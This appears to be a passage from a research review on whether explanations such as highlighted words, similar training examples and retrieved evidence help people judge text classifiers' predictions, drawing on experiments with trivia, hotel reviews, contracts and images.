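The computer teammate compares the question's words so far with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, and takes its guess from the most relevant one. Feng and Boyd-Graber tested three kinds of help for players: a list of guesses with scores, highlights on the words that mattered most, and extracts from the retrieved documents, which they call "evidence". They randomly turned each kind on or off for every question, giving eight combinations, including no help.

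After removing players who answered very few questions, they had 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600. The experts were Quizbowl enthusiasts and the novices came from Mechanical Turk. To separate the effect of each display from the skill of the player and the difficulty of the question, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of a correct answer = player + question + display + state of the game.

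A larger weight means that players were more likely to be right when they saw that display. The most helpful single display was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. The caption to the chart of these weights describes both displays as effective for both groups. The caption to another chart, which shows accuracy with and without each display, singles out evidence as a significant help to novices. Both captions fit the paper's text, and neither supports the survey's table, which reverses the results.

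The survey's error may have come partly from mixing speed with accuracy, which could make highlights seem best for novices. Highlights did more than the other displays to help both groups answer earlier, and novices who saw highlights gave their correct answers significantly earlier in the question.

The regression compares accuracy at the same point in a question, because the state of the game includes how much of the question the player had seen. If highlights encourage a player to answer earlier, with less information, the estimated effect of highlights leaves out the resulting mistakes. This matters most for novices, who trusted the computer too much and played much more aggressively when they had help.

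Evidence and highlights together helped experts more than the sum of their separate effects. When both were shown, players saw the matching words marked in the question and in the retrieved text, which made the two easier to compare. Novices got no extra benefit from the combination.

In one question, the clues described an essay whose author refused to pay a tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The evidence was a passage about Thoreau's refusal to pay the same tax. Three experts who saw the passage correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over. Without the evidence, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

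For another question, participants had to name the author of a book with a preface titled *Ad Lectorem*. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus, and the evidence included the statement that the preface to his book was "not actually by him". That agrees with the question, in which the preface is attributed to someone else. But three experts who saw this evidence rejected the guess, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect the word "not" confused them.

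A retrieved passage about Thoreau contains a fact that answers the trivia question, and a player can check it against the clues. By contrast, a deceptive review of another hotel contains no facts about whether the writer of the review being judged stayed at the hotel it describes. The trivia experiment shows that people can use retrieved training texts, but it may provide little evidence about tasks in which those texts can't establish the answer.

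The contrast between experts and novices is also hard to interpret, because experts competed against each other for prizes while novices played without opponents. Either skill or competition could explain why the most helpful display differed between the two groups.

### Highlights and examples added to a prediction

Lai and Tan's experiment did not establish what examples add for people who see a prediction and can judge how far to trust it. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tested this with claims about contracts. Participants, who had degrees in administration or law and worked in legal jobs, read a non-disclosure agreement and decided whether a claim followed from it, contradicted it or concerned something it did not mention. The classifier, a language model trained for the task, was right on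 88.7% of test claims.

Participants had seven minutes for each claim. After a delay, they could choose to see the classifier's prediction and confidence before making a first decision. Some then saw an explanation and decided again. The highlights marked the most important 5%, 10% or 20% of words in the agreement. The examples were the three training texts that had most influenced the prediction, shown with their correct labels. Their important words were also highlighted so that participants did not have to read three more agreements in full.

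The groups in this table also received feedback after each decision. The last column shows how far people's F1 score fell below the classifier's. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Help | Correct when classifier was right | Correct when classifier was wrong | F1 points below classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| The same, with highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
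| The same, with examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that neither explanation improved people's decisions. The two explanations gave almost identical results. With either one, people did slightly better when the classifier was right and worse when it was wrong. The drop when it was wrong could easily be chance, even though it looks large, because the percentages fit about 7 correct answers out of 26 without an explanation and 4 out of 26 or 27 with one.

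Each group had only 35 to 40 participants, who judged up to six claims each, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of several points. The examples also contained highlights, so the experiment compared highlights on the contract with highlighted examples. People in every group did worse than the classifier alone, partly because they often didn't follow it when it was right. In an earlier version of the task with the same feedback, participants looked at the prediction for fewer than four claims out of six.

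### Why do the results differ?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as this table shows.

| Study | Classifier's accuracy | What accompanied the text | Was the prediction visible? | Participants | Effect of examples on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | 87% | Two reviews with true labels | In some groups | Mechanical Turk workers | Up 3.3 points without the predicted label (not significant), up 7.8 when added to it |
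| Chen and colleagues | 62.5% | Two biographies with true labels and predictions | Yes | Mostly people experienced in machine learning | Up 11.2 points over no help |
| Das and colleagues | 50%, then resampled | Five sentences representing prototypes | In one group | Mechanical Turk workers | Depended on the classifier's accuracy |
| Feng and Boyd-Graber | Changed during each question | Extracts from retrieved texts | In half the combinations | Trivia enthusiasts and Mechanical Turk workers | Improved, most of all for novices |
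| Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues | 89% | Three highlighted texts with true labels | If participants chose to see it | People in legal jobs | No improvement |

Lai and Tan's results differ from Chen and colleagues' partly because the two studies compared different conditions. Chen and colleagues always showed the prediction with the examples, and accuracy on biographies was 11.2 points higher than with no help. When Lai and Tan showed both for hotel reviews, accuracy was 18.6 points higher than with no help.

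The results still differ on which explanation works better when people can see the prediction. Highlights led by 2.8 points for hotel reviews, while examples led by 6.8 points for biographies. Neither lead is statistically significant on its own, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

The classifier's accuracy could explain much of the rest, because persuading people to follow predictions helps much less when the classifier is right on 62.5% of texts than when it is right on 87%. The projections from Chen and colleagues' data and the resampled results from the propaganda study also suggest this. But no experiment in the table randomly assigned people to classifiers of different accuracy while keeping the examples the same.

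The predictions printed beside the neighbours are another possible explanation. Lai and Tan's participants saw only the true labels of the example reviews, so they could not tell whether the classifier had misjudged similar texts. Chen and colleagues use the same idea to explain an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, in which examples did no better than feature-based explanations. Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants could not see when it had misclassified similar cases.

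This can explain only part of the result for biographies. The double warning appeared in fewer than a tenth of judgments, and participants had usually been right in those cases already. In the other 94 judgments, they still improved from 53 correct answers to 65. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would show everyone the same neighbours and true labels and add the classifier's predictions for half the participants.

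Readers' knowledge of the subject probably matters too. Most people know roughly what surgeons and teachers do, so they can see why two biographies are similar and whether the similarity is relevant, but few know what distinguishes a fake hotel review from a real one. Knowing the subject is not enough, though, since legal workers knew theirs and gained nothing from examples.

Chen and colleagues suggest that examples could be especially useful to people who know little, because anyone can understand the warning when a similar example was misclassified. In their experiment, the five people with the lowest accuracy when working alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. But people chosen for their low scores tend to do better the next time even without help, because some of them were unlucky at first.

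Experience with machine learning may have made the warning easier to recognise. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' backgrounds, but with 26 people they could have detected only a very large effect. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared groups that differed in trivia skill rather than machine learning skill.

Another difference is that Chen and colleagues used signed highlights, while Lai and Tan used unsigned ones. But much of the benefit of signed highlights may come from revealing the predicted label, which Chen and colleagues' participants could already see.

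## Do highlights and examples differ in how much information they carry?

For the hotel reviews, highlights and examples apparently didn't differ much in how much information they carried. An explanation can fail to improve accuracy because it contains little information about the correct label, or because readers fail to use that information. Guo and colleagues separated these causes by reanalysing Lai and Tan's data. They estimate that heatmaps and examples each carried about 40 to 50% of what a reader could gain from the reviews. When the label was hidden, people gained much less than that from either.

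### What an ideal reader could learn

Guo and colleagues describe classification as a decision problem. A reader who doesn't know whether a review is deceptive sees a signal, which is whatever information is visible to them, and chooses a label. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Guo and colleagues then calculate the average score of an ideal reader, who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each label and always picks the more probable label. Nobody who sees the same signal can do better on average.

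Without any signal, the ideal reader relies on base rates, meaning how common each label is, and scores

R(nothing) = max P(label),

where the maximum is over the possible labels. With a signal V, the score is

R(V) = Σ P(v) × max P(label | v),

where the sum runs over everything the signal could show. The value of the signal is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose that a collection contains 2,000 reviews, half of them deceptive, and that only two features of a review matter.

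| Mentions Chicago? | Describes the room? | Deceptive | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 675 | 75 |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 225 |
| No | No | 225 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 75 | 675 |

An ideal reader who sees nothing is right 50% of the time. Suppose the explanation highlights *Chicago* wherever it occurs, and the reader sees only the highlights. Of the 1,000 reviews that mention Chicago, 700 are deceptive, and of the other 1,000, 700 are genuine, so the ideal reader scores 70%. With the full text, the reader can answer "genuine" whenever the writer describes the room and "deceptive" otherwise, and scores 90%. The full text adds 40 percentage points of accuracy and the explanation adds 20, so the explanation carries half of the attainable value.

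### Why the explanation adds nothing to the text

The ideal reader in this example still scores 90% with both the text and the highlight, because the text already shows whether the review mentions Chicago.

Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation computed from the text and the prediction. If x is the text, ŷ the prediction and z the explanation, then z is a function of x and ŷ. Anyone who has both and knows the method can work out z, so

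P(label | x, ŷ, z) = P(label | x, ŷ),

and the ideal reader's score doesn't change. The prediction adds nothing either, because the classifier computes it from the text. In the language of economics, the explanation is a "garbling" of the text, a version with the same information or less. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision.

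The proof doesn't quite cover LIME, which removes words at random and can give slightly different weights each time. But the random choices contain no information about the label, so the conclusion still holds.

Examples are a less obvious case because a person could learn from them. The two neighbouring reviews come from the training data, and their labels are evidence about what deceptive reviews look like. But they add nothing for the ideal reader, who already knows how every pattern in a review relates to its label. The same assumption makes the framework awkward to apply to the trivia game, where an ideal reader would know all the answers and gain nothing from a retrieved passage.

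Jessica Hullman, who helped develop the framework, points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the highest achievable score depends on the task, and changing the method of explanation can't raise it. So if people who can read the whole review do better with highlights than with examples, the difference must come from how they use the highlights and examples.

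### How imperfect readers can benefit

Explanations of this kind can't help an ideal reader who has the text, so they can only help people who use the text imperfectly. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen.

Some readers misjudge what the text implies. Suppose a reader of the invented reviews tries to use the description of the room but misreads this clue in three reviews out of ten. Her accuracy is

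0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

If she relies on the highlight instead and never misreads it, she scores 70%. The highlight contains less information than the text, but she loses less of it.

Other readers judge the probabilities correctly but choose inconsistently. Guo and colleagues model this with a softmax rule, which makes better options more likely without guaranteeing them. A reader who knows that a review has a 90% chance of being deceptive then answers "deceptive" with probability

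e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.69,

and is right about 65% of the time. An explanation could help her judge how likely the classifier's label is to be correct. If the label is "deceptive" and she follows it outright with probability 0.9, making her own noisy choice otherwise, she answers "deceptive" about 97% of the time and is right about 88% of the time.

A reader who knows nothing about the task or the classifier can't benefit in either way, because they have no grounds for judging the prediction or the highlighted words. They need something like the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such measures of uncertainty as explanations.

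### What people already know

An explanation can contain plenty of information and still be useless to someone who already has it. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure how much the text could add to people's own judgments. They compare the ideal reader's score with a person's answers alone and with those answers plus the text:

R(answers and text) − R(answers).

The same comparison works for an explanation instead of the text. In the invented collection, suppose one reader always notices whether the writer describes the room and answers accordingly. An ideal reader who saw only her answers would score 90%, and would still score 90% after also seeing the highlights, so the highlights add no information to her answers. Suppose another reader guesses at random. His answers contain no information, so adding the highlights raises the ideal reader's score from 50% to 70%.

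In an example about estimating house prices, Guo and colleagues gave the ideal reader each house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. These features reduced the average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. When the ideal reader already had people's own estimates, adding the features reduced the error by only 9 points, because the estimates already contained well over half of the useful information in the features.

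*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar distinction for predictions. A more accurate AI is more valuable on its own, but for a person using it, the combined value of the AI's signal and their own information is what matters.

The last quantity in Guo and colleagues' framework, the measured effect on people, is the difference in average score between people with and without the explanation. Unlike the ideal reader's gain, it can be negative. It can also exceed the value of the text to an ideal reader if people without the explanation score worse than they would from base rates alone.

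### The hotel reviews

Participants in Lai and Tan's experiment had a lot of room to improve. Half the reviews were deceptive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier labelled 87% of the reviews correctly from their text, so an ideal reader of the text would score at least 37 points above guessing. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time. An ideal reader who saw only one participant's answer would do no better, so the answers contained almost none of the information in the reviews.

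At 40% of the attainable value, either explanation would raise an ideal reader's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so an ideal reader who saw only the heatmap or only the two examples would classify at least about 65% of reviews correctly. People who saw the explanation and the whole review, but no predicted label, classified 57.6% correctly with the heatmap and 54.4% with the examples.

Two other reviews contain so much information about the hidden review because an ideal reader can infer something about it from the ones most similar to it. If those reviews discuss a husband and a weekend in Chicago at length, the hidden one probably does too.

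Both the heatmap and the examples contained useful information that most readers failed to extract, and the failure was somewhat worse for examples. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain why examples helped people less than the heatmap did.

Guo and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who saw the predicted label.

| Added to the label | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
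| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

The intervals overlap heavily, which gives little support to the claim that highlights help and examples don't. But overlap is a crude test here, because all three gains are measured against the same prediction-only group. If that group happened to do badly, all three gains would look too large. The direct comparison between the heatmap and examples avoids this problem, and it did not show a significant difference.

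If the random heatmap's gain of 0.07 is a placebo effect, the content of the real heatmap explains only about 0.03 of its gain, and the content of the examples explains only about 0.01 of theirs.

Even the 0.03 doesn't show that people judged the labels better. Compared with people who saw the random heatmap, people who saw the real one followed correct labels 4.9 points more often and wrong labels 8.2 points more often. The accuracy formula turns these figures into

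0.87 × 4.9 − 0.13 × 8.2 ≈ 3.2 points,

which is the whole difference between the two groups. The real heatmap seems to have made the label more convincing, whether or not it was correct. With only about 200 judgments per group on wrong labels, the 8.2-point rise could be chance, but there is no sign of the fall one would expect if the marked words helped people catch mistakes.

### The sentiment reviews

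Guo and colleagues applied the same method to the sentiment experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which highlights worked no better than showing only the prediction and its confidence. They found that the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, as with the person in the invented example who always notices the description of the room.

In the original study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the model's prediction and confidence classified about 89% of beer reviews correctly, so adding an explanation could have raised accuracy by at most 11 percentage points. The researchers had also chosen unambiguous reviews so that each would have a clear correct answer. Readers of such reviews probably don't need highlights to find the words that express an opinion.

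Better displays or training might help readers of the hotel reviews, because the explanations contain information that those readers lack. Even a perfect display of the same highlights would have added little for readers of the sentiment reviews.

Hullman warns in her article on actionability against giving participants one scoring rule and judging them by another. Lai and Tan paid a fixed bonus for each correct answer, which matches the use of accuracy as the score. In the sentiment experiment, however, Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents for exceeding 90% accuracy or a dollar for exceeding 95%. With 50 reviews, the 46th and 48th correct answers were worth 55 cents each and every other one five cents. Someone who expected to finish just short of a threshold had a reason to gamble on a few answers, even if this lowered their expected accuracy.

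### How reliable are the estimates?

Calculating an ideal reader's score requires knowing how often each signal appears with each label. These frequencies cannot be observed directly for whole texts because each review occurs only once, so an ideal reader who learned from the data would memorise every review's label and score 100%.

Guo and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar texts and similar explanations into clusters and treating each cluster as one signal. Small clusters can still seem somewhat more informative than they are. Suppose 320 reviews are randomly divided into 40 clusters of eight, so that the clusters contain no information. A reader who picks the more common label in each cluster would still appear to be right on about 64% of the reviews. To prevent this, the researchers estimate the probabilities on one part of the data and check them on the rest. They accept a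 set of clusters only if the score falls by less than one percentage point, then use the accepted set with the highest score.

Clustering also discards information. A cluster of reviews may mix different reasons for suspecting deception, and clustering may discard more or less information from ten-word heatmaps than from paired reviews. This could partly explain why the shares for heatmaps and examples are similar. Guo and colleagues also caution that the ideal reader's score is not a guaranteed upper limit if participants saw the original texts, as the hotel-review participants did.

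The reanalysis reconstructs the explanations because the published data did not include the ones participants saw. According to its main text, the heatmaps come from LIME, but Lai and Tan used the weights of their linear classifier. The procedure in its appendix matches the original, marking the ten words with the largest absolute weights. The discrepancy may not matter much, since LIME gives similar scores for a linear classifier.

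The appendix describes the examples as two neighbours of the review, one with the same predicted label and one with a different label. The original pair was one genuine and one deceptive review. If the analysis recorded which neighbour shared the review's predicted label, the pair would partly reveal the prediction, and the estimate would be too high for the examples people actually saw.

The measure also gives some credit to almost any words shown from the review. Ten words highlighted at random may include *Chicago*, so an ideal reader who saw only those words would still learn something. A share of 40 to 50% is therefore not entirely due to how well the method chose the words.

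Finally, the value of an explanation depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a website removes a review only if it is at least 80% likely to be deceptive, because removing a genuine review is worse than leaving a deceptive one up. In the invented collection, the highlight never raises the probability above 70%, so on its own it would never change the decision and would have no value, though the full text would still be useful. When it is unclear how harmful each mistake is, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation's value under many thresholds and reporting the lowest value.

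### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. The AI answers that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but checking whether the drawn one crosses a wall is quick. People can accept the correct answers and spend their effort on the rest. The check can only confirm that there is a way through, because a faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has none.

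Verification can make even a poor AI useful. In another of their examples, the AI is right on 10% of images and a person on 80%. If the person can recognise every correct answer and otherwise works alone, the expected accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Highlights sometimes allow this kind of check. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm confirms the answer. But Fok and Weld also describe a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, which looks like a good reason for the wrong label. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the original task. The AI can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, leading the reader to wrongly reject it.

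On this view, whether people see highlights or examples matters less than whether the displayed text gives them enough information to answer the question, as a retrieved passage sometimes does in the trivia game.

Fok and Weld support their argument by classifying 29 experiments from earlier papers. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's prediction in five of them, and in all five they report that people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They report no such gain in 21 of the others. In the remaining three, people who saw explanations did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence.

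The classification involves some judgment. Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia game is one of the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, who included Fok and Weld, had earlier counted it among the studies without complementary performance. They noted, however, that the trivia paper did not report the computer's exact accuracy on the questions used.

Guo and colleagues disagree that explanations have to allow verification. They argue that an explanation can help people use the text better even if it contains no direct evidence about the label. Whether it helps depends on how well it fits people's existing beliefs about the task and on how their use of the text falls short of the ideal.

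Part of this disagreement comes from using different standards. Fok and Weld ask whether people with the explanation do better than both people working alone and the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues count any improvement over showing people only the prediction. The heatmap's gain of 0.10 meets only Guo and colleagues' standard, because people still did worse than the classifier.

Fok and Weld also accept that following an AI without verifying its answers can be sensible. They suggest judging reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, not by whether its answer turned out to be right. By this standard, an explanation that persuades a hotel-review reader to follow every label improves her strategy, even though she can't use it to check any label and can't outperform the classifier by following it every time.

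Their argument does not apply to people who saw a heatmap without the label, because those people had no answer to verify. This group was still more accurate than people without help.

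## Why is a similar example hard to use?

Guo and colleagues estimate that the two example reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment contained about as much useful information as the heatmap. But people who didn't see the predicted label seem to have gained less from the examples. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Examples take time to read, the classifier and the reader may disagree about which texts are similar, nothing in an example points to the words that matter, and examples can contradict each other or support a wrong answer. Studies of text confirm that examples slow people down, but most of the evidence that the other problems reduce accuracy comes from studies of images.

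### The time it takes to read

Lai and Tan suspected that reading two more reviews was too much effort. If so, examples should slow people down, and people should do better when the examples take less time to read.

Examples slow people down. In Lai and Tan's study, the group shown examples took the longest of the nine groups. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, asked 300 people what certain words reveal about product reviews, and compared each of five displays with giving no help. Only the list of 50 example reviews made the whole task take significantly longer, but people who saw it did not rate the task as significantly more demanding.

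There is less reason to think that saving time would make people more accurate. In the contract experiment by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, highlights let people skim the examples, but the examples still didn't improve their decisions. Reading time also can't explain why examples sometimes don't help with images, which people can compare at a glance.

The choice of examples also affects how long people take. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports an experiment outside text classification in which people looked for a classifier's mistakes. They took 12.9 seconds per item with neighbours chosen to be more representative and 15.7 seconds with ordinary nearest neighbours (p = 0.028). They rated the two kinds of neighbour about equally helpful.

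### Different ideas of similarity

The two invented reviews below could each serve as a neighbour to the earlier invented review, "My stay in Chicago was lovely and the small bathroom was spotless."

| Possible neighbour | Distinct words shared |
|---|---|
| My stay in Chicago was awful and the small lobby was noisy. | 8 |
| We loved our weekend here, especially the tiny, gleaming washroom. | 1 |

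A classifier that counts shared words would choose the complaint, but most readers would choose the other review, which tells almost the same story in different words. A neural network can learn that "washroom" and "bathroom" mean nearly the same thing. But a network trained to detect deception groups reviews by whatever features distinguish the two labels, and no reader may notice those features.

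If this mismatch is the problem, people should do better with neighbours that they themselves see as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tested this with people on two image tasks, telling butterflies from moths and finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. They did not test it on text.

They first collected thousands of similarity judgments. Each participant saw a reference image r and two others, and chose the one that looked more like r. Liu and colleagues then trained a neural network to classify images and match these choices at the same time, by minimising

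λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × max(d(r, s) − d(r, t) + 1, 0),

added up over the training data. Here s is the image that the person chose, t is the one they rejected, and d is the distance between two images in the network's representation. The second term falls to zero only when s is closer to r than t is by at least 1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two goals equal weight.

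New participants then classified images with two labelled examples to help them, one from each class. They did not see a prediction, so the display was like the one Lai and Tan's examples group saw.

| Examples | Accuracy on butterflies and moths | Accuracy on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours from an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random images from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
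| Nearest neighbours from the network trained on human judgments | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifier classified more than 97% of images correctly in both tasks, but its neighbours were no better than random images for X-rays and much worse for butterflies and moths. A classifier can therefore be very accurate and still choose examples that confuse people.

The improvement probably came partly from the example from the wrong class, not only from a closer match in the correct class. When Liu and colleagues asked people to compare the two networks' neighbours from the same class, people preferred the human-aligned network's neighbour only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths, and 52% for X-rays. A less similar example from the wrong class makes the right label easier to choose, because the example from the correct class then looks more similar by comparison.

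It is unclear whether human-aligned neighbours would help with hotel reviews. Butterflies tend to look like other butterflies, so people's sense of similarity is already a clue to the label. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with drawings of imaginary insects, in which head and body size determined the species and the tail and texture were irrelevant. When a simulated person compared only the irrelevant features, accuracy was 75.9% with human-aligned neighbours and 75.3% with ordinary ones. When the simulated person weighted all four features equally, accuracy was 100% with human-aligned neighbours and 92.9% with ordinary ones.

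Readers of hotel reviews may be more like the simulated person who looks at tails and texture. Genuine and deceptive reviews in Lai and Tan's collection describe the same hotels and include both praise and complaints, so a similar story is weak evidence of whether the writer stayed there. In the invented example, the complaint shares "my" and "Chicago" with the original review, and both words are signs of deception. The review most people would find more similar contains neither word.

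There is some evidence that people and algorithms judge the similarity of texts differently. Chen and colleagues chose similar biographies by word counts, but their participants also considered the writing style, the format and the kind of organisation or journal that a biography mentioned. People still did better with examples than alone, but they could also see the classifier's prediction, which may explain some of the improvement.

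### Finding the words that matter

A labelled review may contain a hundred words, only a few of which are relevant to its label. If this is why examples are hard to use, people should learn more from them when shown which words matter.

Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and looked for words that strongly influenced the predictions of positive or negative reviews but seemed neutral or seemed to suggest the opposite. For instance, "problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car product because customers tend to mention it only when the product did not fit.

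Each participant judged four such words and wrote down situations in which a reviewer might use them. Participants also said whether an AI system should treat each word as strong evidence. Qu and colleagues divided them into six groups of 50. One group had no help, and the others saw one or two of these displays:

- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word
- up to five common phrases containing the word for each sentiment, with three sample reviews per phrase
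- a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews

To find the phrases, Qu and colleagues started with the word in a review and added up to five of the surrounding words on each side. They stopped when a language model rated the phrase more than 80% likely to express the review's sentiment. They then picked common phrases that differed in meaning.

Without help, people chose the correct sentiment half the time, no better than guessing. The table shows which displays produced a statistically significant improvement over no help.

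| Display | Correct sentiment | Correct sentiment and accepted the word as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whole reviews helped people think of situations where a customer might use the word, but did not significantly help them decide which sentiment it predicted. The phrases helped with both. They were shown with sample reviews, so that display also gave people examples, organised around the relevant words. This is the best evidence for text that people learn more from examples when they are shown which parts are relevant.

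The pie chart helped because it almost shows participants the answer. If most reviews containing "problems" are positive, a participant can choose "positive" without knowing why. People who saw only the chart did not rate the system as significantly easier to understand or more trustworthy than people without help did. Both combinations of displays improved these ratings, and Qu and colleagues recommend combining displays.

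The comparison between phrases and whole reviews has several weaknesses. Qu and colleagues compared each display with giving people no help, but didn't compare the displays with each other. The phrases also gave people less to read, and the language model had selected them for their clear sentiment. A phrase like "no more problems" is easy to understand, but someone who sees "my husband" in a deceptive hotel review has no idea why it matters.

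Participants in this study also knew which word they were judging. Readers of hotel reviews have to find the important words themselves, which is harder. Whole reviews still did not help here, which suggests that people may need help seeing how writers use a word, even when they know which word to look at.

### Examples that disagree or mislead

Lai and Tan showed participants one genuine and one deceptive review as examples each time, so the examples always supported both answers. Participants could choose the label of the example that seemed more similar, but even if they always identified the more similar one, they would be only as accurate as a classifier that copies its label. If they couldn't tell which was more similar, they would be guessing.

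If people struggle to weigh the two examples against each other, they should do better when one is obviously closer. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing people the nearest image with the predicted label and the furthest image with the other label. With the ordinary classifier's measure of similarity, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 79.5% for butterflies and moths, and from 63.8% to 77.0% for X-rays.

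This makes the choice easier, but it also hints at the prediction, because the example that looks more similar usually has the predicted label. The classifier was almost always right, so following the hint made people more accurate. Liu and colleagues call this "persuasive" support and advise against using it in practice, because it encourages people to follow wrong predictions too.

People also seem to pay attention to how many neighbours agree. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted how a classifier would label an image, and some of them saw the image's four nearest neighbours. These participants' improvement was related to the share of neighbours whose label matched the classifier's answer. The study did not measure how accurately people classify text.

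Examples with different labels can help people check a prediction. In an experiment in *PCNN* (2023), people accepted or rejected a classifier's label for an image. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and another saw one neighbour from each of several likely classes. The paper reports that neighbours from several classes improved human accuracy. If every example comes from the predicted class, a person can't see whether another class matches better.

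For text, there are only hints that disagreement matters. In Qu and colleagues' study, participants who saw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews gave fewer extreme answers, perhaps because the evidence looked balanced. Balanced evidence could make people less decisive without making them less accurate. In Chen and colleagues' biography task, people's accuracy improved by about the same amount whether the classifier had misjudged one of the two neighbours (from 17 to 21 correct out of 34) or judged both correctly (from 36 to 44 out of 60).

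An example can also be too convincing. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs. Some participants also saw highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs, or two similar photographs with highlights.

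| Help besides the suggestion | Switched to a correct suggestion after a wrong answer | Kept a correct answer despite a wrong suggestion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Taken together, the two groups that saw examples were significantly more likely to accept a correct suggestion than the highlights group, and significantly less likely to reject a wrong one than people who saw only the suggestion. As with the hotel reviews, the explanation made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. The AI was right only 58% of the time here, so following it more often did not improve accuracy.

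Casolin and colleagues also asked people to guess the AI's suggestion from the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw good-quality examples guessed it about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlights. They could therefore understand the AI's conclusion without becoming more suspicious of it. A photograph of the wrong species that looks very much like the bird explains the mistake well, but it also makes the mistake more believable.

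Examples did not cause this harm with the biographies, perhaps because people could spot the classifier's errors from the labels printed beside each neighbour. Casolin and colleagues did not show such labels.

### Does it help to mark the shared words?

Marking the words that a review shares with its neighbours would address several of these problems. It would save reading time, show why the classifier considers two texts similar, and direct attention to particular words. It could also suggest which label a word supports, which unsigned highlights do not. If *my* and *Chicago* are marked in both the review and a deceptive neighbour, the neighbour's label suggests that those words are signs of deception. But a single neighbour is weak evidence. The word *small* may also appear in a deceptive review, and a reader who takes it as a sign of deception would be wrong.

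Experiments on text don't settle whether highlights make examples more useful. Combining highlights with retrieved passages gave an extra benefit to expert Quizbowl players but not to novices. The contract experiment had no group with unmarked examples, so it can't show whether the marks helped.

In an experiment with images, Casolin and colleagues found that examples with highlights were no better than examples or highlights alone. They suspect that the combined display contained too much information, because it presented much the same evidence in two ways.

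*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) tested a simpler form of marking. One box was drawn around an important part of an image and another around the matching part of its neighbour. In one case, a classifier had labelled a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes marked the lemon in both pictures. The 163 participants rated from 1 to 5 how correct the classifier's labels were. They saw 24 misclassified images, half with boxes and half without, and 8 correctly classified ones.

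The boxes made a difference only to some ambiguous images. After seeing the results, Kenny and colleagues separated out the mistakes that people had found fairly reasonable. One of the two sets of images had four of these, and their average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test, or about 0.07 in the more usual two-sided test). They report no such effect in the other set.

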